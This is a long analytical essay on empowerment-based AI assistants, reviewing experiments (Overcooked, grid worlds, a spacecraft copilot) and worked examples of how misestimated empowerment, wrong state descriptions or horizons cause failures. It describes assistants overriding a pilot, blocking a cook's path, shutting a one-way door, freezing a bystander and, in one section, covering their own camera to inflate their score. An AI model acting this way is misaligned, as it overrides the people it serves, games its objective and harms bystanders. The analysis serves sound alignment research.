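If filling a gap takes two seconds and correcting a wrong guess takes eight, the assistant should leave a gap whenever p, the probability that its guess is right, is below 0.75. At p = 0.5, guessing takes four seconds on average and a gap takes two. At p = 0.9, guessing takes 0.8 seconds on average, so leaving a gap loses 1.2 seconds. An unnecessary gap never adds more than two seconds, compared with eight for a wrong guess.

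Zhu and colleagues assume that filling a gap takes less effort than correcting a mistake, and they accept that this may not hold for small mistakes such as typing errors. They also state the rule as an entropy threshold, which assumes that the possible tokens are about equally likely. With the same values for effort, the threshold is about 0.29 nats. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so following the rule would mean leaving a gap even though guessing takes less effort on average. This matters for any method that uses unpredictability to decide when to stop.

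In three million real interactions, Zhu and colleagues found that 61% of suggestions were ones that users either accepted and then edited, or rejected before writing something more than 80% similar. Assistants often get most of a suggestion right and a few details wrong. When Zhu and colleagues trained assistants to leave gaps at uncertain points, the expected editing effort fell by 19% to 50%.

These assistants try to predict the code the user wants, and their training rewards them for saving the user effort, not for maximizing empowerment. They still fail more mildly than assistants that always guess, which suggests that much of the benefit in the coding study could come from the option to stop rather than from empowerment.

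An assistant that stops helping fails mildly only if the person can manage alone. A programmer can finish a line without help, but the person on the grid can't move the blocks, and an inexperienced pilot may crash if the copilot suddenly stops helping.

### Does predicting someone's text mean inferring their goal?

Ellis and colleagues say that they do not try to infer the person's goal. Their method has no list of goals and no reward function for the person. However, they instruct the assistant to "infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be", and predicting the code well often depends on some idea of what the program is for.

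Text can be predictable because it is likely whatever the person's goal is, or because a language model has inferred the goal with high confidence. Suppose a person could be writing either of two programs, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the next line has a probability of 0.95 in both programs, the model predicts it with probability 0.95, and the assistant can complete it without knowing which program the person has in mind. Now suppose the line has a probability of 0.95 in the first program and 0.01 in the second, but the model gives the first program a probability of 0.98. The model then predicts the line with probability 0.93. Both predictions pass the threshold of 0.80 from the simulations, although the second depends on a confident inference about the person's goal.

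The method can therefore make the kind of mistake it is supposed to avoid. For example, once a programmer names a function "median", the next few lines are easy to predict. If the programmer wants even-length lists to return the lower of the two middle values instead of their average, the assistant may confidently suggest the wrong code. The damage is usually small because the suggestion is short and the programmer can reject it.

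Ellis and colleagues tested their method only on competitive programming problems, and they warn that real-world code may need a better way of estimating what people are likely to write. Someone who starts a program conventionally but wants something unusual would be a harder test, because the assistant would have no obvious reason to stop.

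## When empowerment is badly estimated or the person is misjudged

The fourth step of the argument is that errors in measuring empowerment only make an assistant less useful. In the original grid experiments, a rough estimate did almost no harm, but those grids had at most four blocks and the simulated person never took a wrong turn. The step looks much weaker when the assistant has to estimate empowerment in a busier world, or when it misjudges how reliably the person chooses.

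### How assistants estimate influence

Exact empowerment takes too much computation in all but small worlds, so Du and colleagues estimate it in their spacecraft experiment using the variance of the end states from ten random simulations, or rollouts. For a swinging pendulum, whose true empowerment was already known, this estimate correctly peaks when the pendulum is upright.

The spread of end states roughly approximates H(S), the uncertainty about the outcome. The shortcut leaves out H(S | A), the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. This does no harm if noise is small and equal everywhere, as Du and colleagues assume. But the lift in the earlier example stops at random whichever button the person presses. If a simulator presses buttons at random, this lift and a working one both spread people evenly over four rooms, so they get the same score, although the working lift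 gives the person 2 bits of empowerment and the random one gives none.

A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues raised the more worrying case of a wheelchair that uses this estimate to empower its occupant. Using a pedestrian crossing almost always leads to the other side of the street, while crossing through traffic can end in many ways, so the wheelchair might take its occupant through traffic. Du and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the estimate is sensitive to noise that varies between states.

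The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* learns from recorded interaction instead, as follows:

1. The person and the assistant act together. The program stores each state, both actions, and a state from a random number of steps later.
2. A neural network sees a state and both actions, and learns to pick out the later state that really followed from a batch of later states taken from other moments.
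3. A second network learns the same task without seeing the person's action.
4. The program subtracts the second network's score from the first. Up to a constant, the difference estimates

$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

5. The assistant learns by trial and error to make this difference large, and the cycle repeats.

Here s⁺ is the later state, a^R is the assistant's action, and a^H is the person's action. Averaged over many moments, the difference is the mutual information between the person's action and the later state.

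One lift goes to the chosen room 70% of the time and otherwise to one of the other three. Someone who can't see which button the person pressed would give each room a probability of 0.25, while someone who can would give the chosen room 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The difference in log probability is log₂(0.7/0.25), or 1.49 bits, when the lift goes to the chosen room, and log₂(0.1/0.25), or −1.32 bits, when it doesn't. The average is 0.64 bits, which is the lift's true empowerment. For the lift that stops at random, the button doesn't affect where it stops, so the score is zero.

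So noise doesn't distort this method's estimates once the networks have learned the right probabilities. Until then, the assistant acts on estimates that mean very little. The assistant also learned less well when Myers and colleagues hid its own action from the networks, especially on grids with many blocks.

### Worse than moving at random

Myers and colleagues compared the two estimates in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players stood in for the person. The other cook was one of four assistants: one that used the learned estimate, one that used the rollout estimate, one that inferred a reward from the person's behaviour, and one that moved at random. The table gives their scores in three kitchens.

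| Kitchen | Learned estimate | Reward inference | Rollout estimate | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The learned estimate did best in every kitchen. The paper's text discusses only Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, and describes the rollout method as "no better than a random controller" in both. That is true but seriously understates how badly the method did in Cramped Room, where the rollout assistant scored 93% less than the random one. In Asymmetric Advantages it scored 38% less. The two were about equal only in Coordination Ring. The Cramped Room figures are averages over 15 training runs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

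Reward inference also does badly here. It scored 43% less than the random assistant in Cramped Room and about the same as it in the other two kitchens, which gives some support to the worry about inferring the wrong reward. But the method with the worst result in Cramped Room was designed to empower the person. The fourth step is false in two of the three kitchens when the comparison is with a random assistant. The paper gives no score for a person cooking alone, so it is unclear whether the rollout assistant also left the person worse off than they would have been without it.

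The grid experiments show a similar decline. Myers and colleagues ran the task designed by Du and colleagues with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, the rollout and learned methods of estimating empowerment ended up about equally good, though the learned one took longer to train. With more blocks, the rollout assistant did worse than the random one, while the learned estimate did much better. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on every grid except the easiest, even though the goal-inference assistant had a model of how the world worked. The harder grids therefore mostly favour the learned estimate of empowerment over all the other methods, and don't favour goal inference over empowerment.

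Bad measurement may not explain the whole collapse. The rollout method rewards the ability to reach any state at all, while the learned estimate rewards the influence of what the person actually tends to do. A cook repeats a small number of useful actions, so rewarding the ability to reach any state might have produced poor help even if that ability had been measured perfectly. Separating the two explanations would require calculating exact empowerment in Overcooked, which the paper does not do. The person was also simulated. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier work on goal-agnostic assistance mostly paired one assistant with one simulated user.

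### How a poor estimate gets in the way

Myers and colleagues don't explain why the rollout assistant did so badly. Something systematic must have gone wrong, because if its estimates had simply been useless, with errors that changed from moment to moment, it should have behaved much like the random assistant.

Part of the trouble is probably that random actions achieve very little in a kitchen. A cook in Overcooked has six possible actions. If serving a dish takes ten particular actions in a row, a random sequence of ten will serve it about once in 60 million attempts. The simulated sequences almost never reach the states a cook cares about, so the estimate mainly reflects how freely the cook can move around, and an assistant could ignore the cooking completely without lowering its score.

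That would make an assistant useless, but not an obstacle. To become an obstacle, it only has to err consistently. Suppose the only way to the stove is through a single square. A random assistant that wanders onto the square will leave a move or two later, but one that slightly overestimates the value of standing there will stay. The person then can't get to the stove, even if the error is tiny and has nothing to do with them.

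The scores fit this explanation only loosely. The shortfall was largest in Cramped Room, where the cooks share a tight space, and smaller in Asymmetric Advantages, where a counter keeps them apart. But the cooks can also block each other in Coordination Ring, and there the rollout assistant did about as well as the random one. (Scores in that kitchen were so low that there was little left to lose.)

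An accurate score gives an assistant a reason to step aside. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot on a grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The grid was small enough for the robot to keep a separate estimate for every situation. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door, and then move out of the person's way. The fourth step of the argument relies on this incentive to step aside.

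Even the better estimate in Overcooked doesn't always lead to the quickest help. In one example from Coordination Ring, the assistant waits for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds one itself, although another pot is nearly full. It follows the person's lead because that increases the effect of the person's actions.

The damage from a bad estimate also depends on what the assistant can do. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from the coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, but a cook has no such option when an assistant is blocking the stove.

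### Offering too many options

An assistant can predict the world perfectly and still misjudge the person. Heitzig and Potham analyse a simple case in which a robot decides how many options to offer. Each of the k options leads to a different outcome, and the person wants one of them. The person is Boltzmann-rational, and the outcome they want is worth 1 to them while every other outcome is worth 0. Their chance of picking the right option is

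$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}$$

Every extra option is one more thing that the person could pick by mistake. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, the person's power is log₂(k × C^ζ), where a higher ζ gives more weight to attaining goals reliably. Adding options raises k and lowers C. The two effects balance when the number of options is about

$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

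Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. If the person's real β is also 2, the best menu has about six options, and the person gets the one they want about 60% of the time. The next table shows what happens to this person when the robot assumes a different β.

| β that the robot assumes | Options it offers | Success it expects | Real success | Real power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% | 0.63 bits |
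| 2 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 3 | 19 | 53% | 29% | 0.69 bits |
| 4 | 54 | 51% | 12% | −0.31 bits |
| 5 | 147 | 50% | 5% | −1.55 bits |

Real success falls steadily as the robot overrates the person, with no sudden drop, but it has no floor, so this isn't graceful degradation. Once the robot assumes a β above about 3.7, the person has less power by Heitzig and Potham's own measure than the 0 bits they would have with only one option.

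The success rates in the example assume that the menu always includes the outcome the person wants, even when the menu is short. If they are instead equally likely to want any of 54 outcomes, a menu of six includes the right one only one time in nine. They then get what they want 6.6% of the time, compared with 12% when the robot offers all 54. On this assumption, the robot that overrates the person serves them better. The long menu still harms people whose goal would have been on the short one, and whether it is worse overall depends on how much weight reliability deserves.

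The contrast with Overcooked probably arises because a slightly wrong β makes the menu only slightly too long or too short, and a robot that offers too much never removes the option the person wants. In the kitchen, a slightly wrong estimate can move the assistant from beside the only route to the stove into the middle of it. But the Overcooked experiment compares a few finished methods rather than making one estimate gradually worse, so the decline between a good estimate and a terrible one might be smooth there too.

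In the menu model, we can also give the same wrong β to an assistant that infers goals. Suppose a person with a β of 2 picks one of six options, and an assistant that assumes a β of 4 has to decide whether to act on that choice. The assistant is 92% sure that the person picked what they wanted, when it should be 60% sure. If acting is worth 1 when the choice is right and −2 when it is wrong, the assistant expects to gain 0.75 for the person by acting. It therefore acts, which leaves the person 0.21 worse off on average than if it had done nothing.

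With the same stakes, a person averages −1.63 with the 54-option menu and −0.21 with the six-option menu, so the same error leaves them 1.42 worse off with the larger menu. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only one of the two assistants decides how many options there are. Still, it gives no reason to think an assistant with a power-based objective is safer when it overrates people.

### Does leaving out the human model help?

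Empowerment in the original sense has no β, so designers can't get β wrong. But it treats everyone as if they never made mistakes. A menu of six working options gives a person log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of empowerment, a menu of 54 gives 5.8, and a menu of 1,000 gives about 10. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would therefore always add another option, even though a person with a β of 2 would pick the right one from the menu of 1,000 less than 1% of the time.

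Heitzig and Potham show that, for a fully rational person who makes a single choice, their measure of power is always at least as large as empowerment when ζ is 1. If the person makes mistakes, this may not hold, because the measure falls while empowerment stays the same. They conclude that empowerment, in a sense, describes fully rational people. For a menu, leaving out the human model therefore has the same effect as assuming that β is infinite.

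Effective empowerment depends on how the person really behaves, but it still doesn't distinguish mistakes from intended choices. Someone who presses the wrong button in a working lift determines where it goes just as much as someone who presses the right one, so the mutual information between button and destination is the same whether or not they meant to press that button.

Heitzig and Potham's model of a robot that asks for confirmation shows how much ignoring a person's mistakes can reduce their chance of getting the action they want. Their formula gives the probability that the person eventually gets that action, discounted by 1% for every step of delay. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the result is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once and 0.96 when it asks for one confirmation. If they are wrong 30% of the time, it is 0.69 with no confirmation, 0.82 with one and 0.86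 with two.

A robot that assumes an error rate of 10% when the real rate is 30% asks once instead of twice and loses about 0.04. A robot that assumes no errors never asks and loses about 0.16. So in this case even a rather inaccurate model of human error provides most of the benefit, and misjudging the person does much less harm than it does with menus.

Ignoring mistakes is also less of a problem when extra options don't confuse people. For example, if a robot unlocks another door down the corridor, walking through the right one is no harder. The players in the spacecraft study made mistakes all the time, and the empowerment bonus still helped them land.

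### Whose understanding should count?

Mistakes matter more when they can do lasting damage. Suppose a child can go to any of four rooms or end up at the bottom of a steep staircase, and an assistant can put a fence across the top of the stairs. If the child never slips, the fence reduces the possible outcomes from five to four, and the child's empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2. An assistant that assumes the child never slips would therefore leave the stairs open.

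Suppose the child slips and falls 10% of the time, whichever room they are heading for. Without the fence, their empowerment is about 1.92 bits, so the fence now raises it. By this measure, the fence is worth having only if the child slips more than about 7.5% of the time. That threshold is far too high because the calculation treats lying injured at the bottom of the stairs as one more outcome the child can choose. If it also accounted for everything an injured child could no longer do, it would justify the fence at a much lower risk.

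Defenders of empowerment answer that injury and death take away far more options than a fence does, so an assistant that understands the danger of stairs will put up a fence. They think it should rely on its own understanding of the world, which is better than the child's, and that it doesn't need a model of human irrationality. Critics reply that a perfectly rational child would not fall, so the fence only makes sense if the assistant expects mistakes. Working out which mistakes people make is a large part of the problem that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

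The critics seem right that the assistant needs to know something about the child. The assistant can predict what a fall would do just by understanding stairs, but the decision also depends on how likely this child is to fall. A designer could model slipping as a property of the staircase instead of the child, but the assistant would still have to estimate the same probability.

The defenders can reasonably say that clumsiness is manageable, since an assistant can learn how often children slip without knowing which room they want to reach. Addictive drugs are a harder case, because whether someone who takes one is making a mistake may depend on what they want from their life, and a goal-agnostic assistant has no beliefs about that.

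Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design uses both kinds of understanding. The robot uses the person's own beliefs to predict what they would do in pursuit of each goal, then uses its own beliefs to calculate whether they would succeed. In the staircase example, it would predict that the child runs towards the stairs because the child sees no danger, and would then use its own beliefs to work out what happens next. This seems better than using either set of beliefs for both steps. If the robot assumed that the child knew as much about the stairs as it does, it would expect the child to stay away from them. It would expect no injury if it judged the result by the child's beliefs.

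The robot also assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say this assumption isn't meant to be realistic. It gives the robot a reason to make commitments, because people can plan better once they know what it won't do. A wrong model of people can therefore be useful if designers choose the error for its effect on the robot's behaviour.

Most errors in judging what people can handle won't happen to help them, and they can go in either direction. A robot that overrates people might leave the stairs open or offer 54 options. One that underrates them might fence off far too much, taking away choices that an adult who understood the risk wanted to keep.

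Heitzig and Potham also allow β to vary between situations, which gives the robot a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well. This could make errors worse. Suppose a person's real β is 2 in two situations, but the robot estimates it at 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The robot will prefer the second situation because it thinks the person chooses more reliably there, but it is overrating them, and it will offer them 54 options.

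## When the state description or the time horizon is wrong

An assistant can judge a person's abilities correctly, predict the world accurately, and still increase the wrong quantity. Its designers decide which outcomes count as different and how far ahead it looks. A bad decision about either can make the assistant useless or cause it to lock a door the person was about to use.

### Counting differences that don't matter

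Suppose a person is in a room with two shut exits and an electronic wall that can show 16 patterns. The assistant has enough power to open the exits or run the wall, but not both. Opening the exits would give the person log₂ 2, or 1 bit of empowerment, while control of the wall would give them log₂ 16, or 4 bits. To maximize empowerment, the assistant powers the wall and leaves the exits shut, so the person stays in the room.

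The assistant has measured the person's influence correctly, but the state description wrongly gives a new pattern the same weight as a new location. If the description left out the wall, the exits would score 1 bit and the wall 0. With the wall included, two patterns would tie with the exits, and three would beat them at 1.58 bits. One extra pattern therefore turns the help from good to useless. If the exits were open at first and the assistant diverted their power to the wall, the person would be worse off than without help.

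Effective empowerment gives some protection, because the switch counts only if the person uses it. But someone who idly cycles through three patterns produces 1.58 bits, and someone who always leaves by the same exit produces none. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, but a goal can include many states, so a designer could put all 16 patterns under a single goal. That would fix the problem, but it depends on the designer's judgment that people don't care about the patterns.

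In an experiment by Salge and colleagues, changing only the state description changes which states have the highest empowerment. An agent on a grid can push a box. If its sensor records only the agent's position, every square has the same empowerment. If the sensor also records the box's position, the squares near the box have the highest empowerment, even though the agent can do the same things in both cases.

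In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove a similar result for an agent that maximizes its own empowerment. The agent has a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day and a display whose digit changes when the agent presses a button. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns the display off for good, or keep the display. The display gives it 1 bit of empowerment at every second step, and knowing about the alarm gives it none, so it always keeps the display, however many steps ahead it measures its influence. An assistant that maximized a person's empowerment in the same way would presumably keep the person's gadgets working rather than let the person learn something important.

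A state description with too much detail everywhere is less harmful than one with too much detail in one place. If the description included every action the person had ever taken, any two sequences of actions would lead to different states, and every situation would offer the same empowerment. The assistant would have no reason to help or to interfere. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) reports a similar effect when a simulation contains too little noise. All the resulting states count as distinct, so empowerment is always close to its maximum.

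### Leaving out something that does matter

Suppose a person on a platform can reach eight cells, and a guard rail keeps them out of a ninth at the edge of a drop. The assistant's description records which cell the person is in, but not whether they are injured. Removing the rail raises the person's empowerment from log₂ 8 to log₂ 9, a gain of 0.17 bits. Because the description omits injury, the assistant counts no harm against this small gain, so it favors removing the rail despite the serious risk.

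*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this kind of omission in rewards. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing indefinitely. A robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot optimizes it as far as possible.

Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. If such an attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise one the objective includes, and get a higher score.

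Driving the values omitted from an objective to their minimum may not be terrible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective includes only the first two, which start at about 3.7 each, while the other two start at 6, for a total of 19.5. As the system optimizes, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero, if zero is the lowest they can go.

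The second theorem describes a worse outcome, in which full optimization eventually pushes the person below any level of well-being we choose, however low. This requires that some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that the possible states better than any given level form a bounded set, so that extreme changes in any direction are either impossible or bad.

The first theorem's argument about trading one attribute for another applies to empowerment whenever worsening something outside the description lets the assistant give the person more influence. But empowerment differs from the objectives in the theorems in two ways that favour it. First, it has a ceiling in a finite world, because the person can't reach more states than there are. Once they can reach all of them, further sacrifices gain nothing. (A designer could cap a reward too.)

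Second, empowerment depends indirectly on many things the state description omits. An injured, exhausted or penniless person can usually do less, so the score may fall even if the description leaves out health and money. This helps only if the assistant can predict the loss and looks far enough ahead to count it. Pain, fear and loss of privacy may not reduce what a person can do, and in that case the score gives the assistant no reason to avoid them. Empowerment probably protects more of what people value than a narrow reward does, but an assistant maximizing it can still push whatever it misses to an extreme.

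*Consequences of Misaligned AI* suggests two remedies: the robot can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or people can keep updating its objective. The first would save the guard rail, but it requires the assistant to leave alone things it can't identify. The second works less well for empowerment than for reward. A reward that penalizes injury discourages it, but adding injury to a state description makes it count as one more outcome, as with the child on the stairs. Removing the rail would then gain 0.32 bits of empowerment instead of 0.17.

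A longer horizon helps, but not enough. Suppose a fall leaves the person permanently unable to move, so their empowerment is 0 bits at every later step. If the assistant adds up empowerment over ten steps, it will remove the rail unless the chance of falling is above about 2.3% per step. Over 100 steps, that threshold drops to about 0.2%. In both cases, the assistant accepts up to roughly a one-in-five chance that the person will be unable to move by the end of the horizon.

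In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study highly capable agents that optimize a fixed score for outcomes. They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences the score must contain to avoid results worse than a chosen safety threshold. The limit grows as individual outcomes become less likely to be attainable. If any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the limit could easily be millions of bits.

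The theorem that a goal-agnostic score contains almost no information about a particular person's preferences doesn't apply directly to empowerment. It assumes the score was fixed without knowledge of how the particular environment works, but an assistant uses that knowledge to calculate empowerment. The basic version also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Defenders of empowerment reject this assumption because they think people generally do better in states where they can act.

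### An assistant that can cover its own camera

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the person and the assistant use the same description of the world. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might resort to reward hacking, or raising its score in a way its designers didn't intend.

They don't give an example, but here is one. Suppose a person goes to the kitchen every morning and to the study every afternoon, and the assistant's camera shows a clock. The time already determines which way the person will go, so their action provides no new information and their effective empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant blocks the camera's view of the clock, the person seems to the assistant equally likely to go either way. Their action now reveals where they will end up, so their effective empowerment rises to 1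 bit, although nothing has changed for them.

This trick works because effective empowerment measures what an action reveals beyond what the assistant already knows. Empowerment in the original sense is less vulnerable to it, because its average over situations never rises when less is known about the current situation, according to a proof that Salge and colleagues cite. Covering the lens doesn't harm the person directly, but the assistant would choose it over doing something useful worth half a bit.

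### A door that opens only one way

Suppose a person is in a hall with eight ordinary exits. A ninth door leads to a studio, where they will have two options at each step and can't return to the hall. At each step in the hall, they have a 10% chance of going through that door. The assistant can leave the door open or shut it for good, and it adds up the person's empowerment over a fixed number of steps.

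With the door shut, the person has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, at every step. With it open, they have log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, while they are in the hall, and 1 bit once they are in the studio. Over T steps, the total with the door open is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\,0.9^t \log_2 9 + (1 - 0.9^t) \times 1\,\right]$$

| Steps the assistant counts | Door open | Door shut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 bits | 3.00 bits |
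| 2 | 6.12 bits | 6.00 bits |
| 3 | 8.88 bits | 9.00 bits |
| 10 | 24.13 bits | 30.00 bits |

If the assistant counts three steps instead of two, it shuts the door instead of leaving it open, and someone who wants to use the studio goes from certain success to certain failure. If the assistant uses a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps, it shuts the door whenever γ is above about 0.46, which includes the 0.9 that Myers and colleagues used.

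Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to carry out even an irreversible order eventually, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal. But in the model they use to show this, the robot must choose a finite number of confirmations, so it can't refuse. They also assume that the robot gives no weight to the person's later power.

Their way of adding up power over time makes the robot more cautious about the studio, because it penalizes periods of low power. With the person's power in bits taken from the table, all the inequality and risk parameters set to 1, and almost no discounting, the total is −log₂ of the expected sum of 2^(−power) over the steps. Over two steps, this is 2.00 for shutting the door and 1.94 for leaving it open, so this robot would shut the door one step sooner.

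An experiment in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) shows how much the horizon can matter in practice. They trained a helper to increase the variety of positions that another program, the leader, could reach. The leader was trying to get to an apple. In one grid, it could reach the apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. In the other, the apple was in a dead end and the leader needed no help.

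With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper stood at the entrance to the dead end and blocked the leader, which is clearly worse than no help. With a long horizon and the same discount factor, it kept out of the way and also opened the door in the first grid. Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested Du and colleagues' method with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only at 3 steps and blocked the dead end at 3 and 12, so none of the three horizons worked in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the rough estimate of empowerment partly causes these failures, because it also includes some of the helper's own influence.

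A longer horizon improved the paper's helper, but it makes the assistant in the studio example worse. This is probably because the leader can walk back out of a dead end, so a helper that looks further ahead counts the places outside it again. The person in the studio never gets the other options back, so every extra step in the horizon adds to the loss. So designers can't assume that a longer or a shorter horizon is always safer.

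### Keeping options open against making commitments

Du and colleagues saw a similar conflict in their spacecraft game. Of the weights they tried for the empowerment bonus, 0.001 worked best. Higher weights generally made the copilot focus more on steadying the spacecraft. If the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and could prevent landing. This makes sense given how they estimated empowerment, because a hovering spacecraft can move to many more places than a landed one.

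Suppose landing is worth 100 points and ends the game, while hovering earns an empowerment bonus of 5 per step before weighting. Over 1,000 steps, a weight of 0.001 makes hovering worth 5 points, so the copilot should land. At any weight above 0.02, hovering is worth more than landing. The steadying effect may increase gradually with the weight, but the better choice switches from landing to hovering at 0.02.

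Defenders of empowerment reply that the game is too short. A real spacecraft would run out of fuel and crash, while a pilot who landed could get out and do other things for years. If hovering gives 3 bits per step for 20 steps and then nothing, and landing gives 1 bit per step indefinitely, landing is better for any assistant that looks more than 60 steps ahead. This is a good answer when the commitment leads to more options later, but it doesn't help a pilot who wants to land because the journey is over.

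Critics also object that an assistant with a long horizon would never let people spend their money. Suppose a person has ten banknotes, their future options are proportional to their money, and they want to spend one note on a meal at home. Buying the meal lowers their empowerment by log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits, at every later step. If being free to buy it counts as 1 bit now, an assistant that counts seven or more later steps will prevent the purchase. Defenders point out that people earn money back, and that much spending exchanges one kind of influence for another, as when paying for a dinner with friends strengthens the friendships. They concede that some pleasures are worth having for their own sake, and that an assistant would need a separate model of people's short-term wants. Such a model would bring back part of the inference that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

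The family in Myers and colleagues' example, who give up many possible holidays to have a child, could run into both kinds of error. A description with a lot of detail about travel and little about family life would include most of what they lose but little of what they gain. But even a perfect description might show that they have fewer options overall, and they may know this and want a child anyway.

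Judging whether the horizon is right therefore requires knowing something about what the person wants. Two steps is a good horizon for someone who wants the studio, and three is better for someone who might wander in by mistake. In each experiment, Jung and colleagues informally chose the shortest horizon that produced the effect they wanted. Du and colleagues could tune the weight of their bonus because they knew players wanted to land. Designers of an assistant for someone whose goals are unknown don't have a known result to aim for.

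### Gradual and sudden failures

These errors differ in how quickly they take effect and in what they do to the person.

| Error | How the failure develops | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Too much detail everywhere | Gradually, as situations come to look equally good | Little or no help |
| Too much detail in one place | Suddenly, once the patterns outnumber the exits | Useless help, or shut exits |
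| Something important left out | Gradually if the assistant trades it away bit by bit, suddenly if one action does the damage | Serious harm that the score doesn't reflect |
| Assistant can hide information from itself | Suddenly, once hiding it scores higher than helping | Lost help |
| Horizon too long for a permanent choice | Suddenly, between one horizon and the next | A blocked goal |

A very long horizon can also be harmless. In a maze of 100 squares, Salge and colleagues found that empowerment over 5 steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, meaning the agent could reach between 11 and 46 squares, depending on where it started. Over 100 steps, it could get from any square to any other, so every square scored the same. With that horizon, an assistant in the maze would stop helping but would have no reason to get in the way.

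Soft maximization makes the sudden failures more gradual only when the scores are close. If β_r is 5, the assistant in the studio example leaves the door open about 60% of the time when it counts two steps, 40% when it counts three, and about one time in 700 million when it counts ten.

The one-way door is also a counterexample to the fourth step of the argument for empowerment, which assumes that blocking the person lowers the assistant's score. Here, blocking raises an accurate score, and raises it more the more the person wants to go through. An assistant that counts two steps shuts the door if the person takes it more than about 16% of the time at each step, and one that counts three steps does so above about 8%. If the person is certain to go straight to the studio, the two-step score is 4.17 bits with the door open and 6 with it shut. The assistant has no belief about the person's goal,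 but it uses a prediction of what they will do.

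## Harm to people whose empowerment is not counted

So far, the person harmed by a flawed objective has been the one the assistant was trying to help, but many assistants would also work around other people. A care robot in a family home might measure one person's empowerment perfectly and still leave the rest of the family out of its objective. Omitting a person is a misspecification, just like omitting injury from a state description. The omitted person also lacks the protection that the fourth step of the argument relies on. An accurate score falls when the assistant blocks most of the user's options, but blocking someone else's options doesn't change the score unless the user is affected too.

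### Freeing one person by shutting in another

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied this problem on small simulated grids in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Each grid contains an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander earn independent rewards for reaching their own goals, which the assistant can't see. The simulated people first learned to get around alongside an assistant that acted at random. Their behaviour then stayed fixed while the real assistant learned, so they couldn't adapt to it.

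Bystander disempowerment is how much less effective empowerment the bystander has with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant. If the bystander has 1.2 bits with the random assistant and 0.9 with the trained one, the disempowerment is 0.3 bits.

Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. For each situation, they calculate how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, then add up the excess. Suppose the reference assistant acts at random and pushes a box across the bystander's path 20% of the time, while the trained one does so 90% of the time. If the situation comes up three times, the excess is 2.1 pushes (ignoring discounting). The theorem shows that disempowerment arises when an assistant systematically favours such actions. It does not show whether an assistant that maximizes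 empowerment causes more of this harm than one that infers goals.

Four hand-designed grids show what these actions look like. In the first, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander has more empowerment than the user. The assistant learned to push a box to one side, which helped the user but blocked the hallway the bystander needed. The user would have done just as well if the assistant had moved out of the way. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its objective did not reward doing so.

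Limiting what the assistant could do didn't stop it from harming the bystander. In the second grid, it could push boxes but not pull them. It helped the user less than in the first grid but harmed the bystander about as much, and some of its pushes couldn't be undone. In the third grid, it had no body and moved boxes from a distance, so it couldn't block anyone's path, but the bystander still lost empowerment.

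In the fourth grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It did this more often as training went on, although its only objective was to increase the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried four goal-agnostic objectives on each grid, and all four disempowered the bystander, so the harm isn't specific to one way of measuring influence.

They then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The harm also occurred when the user and the bystander wanted different things, so it came from the shape of the space, not from a conflict between their goals.

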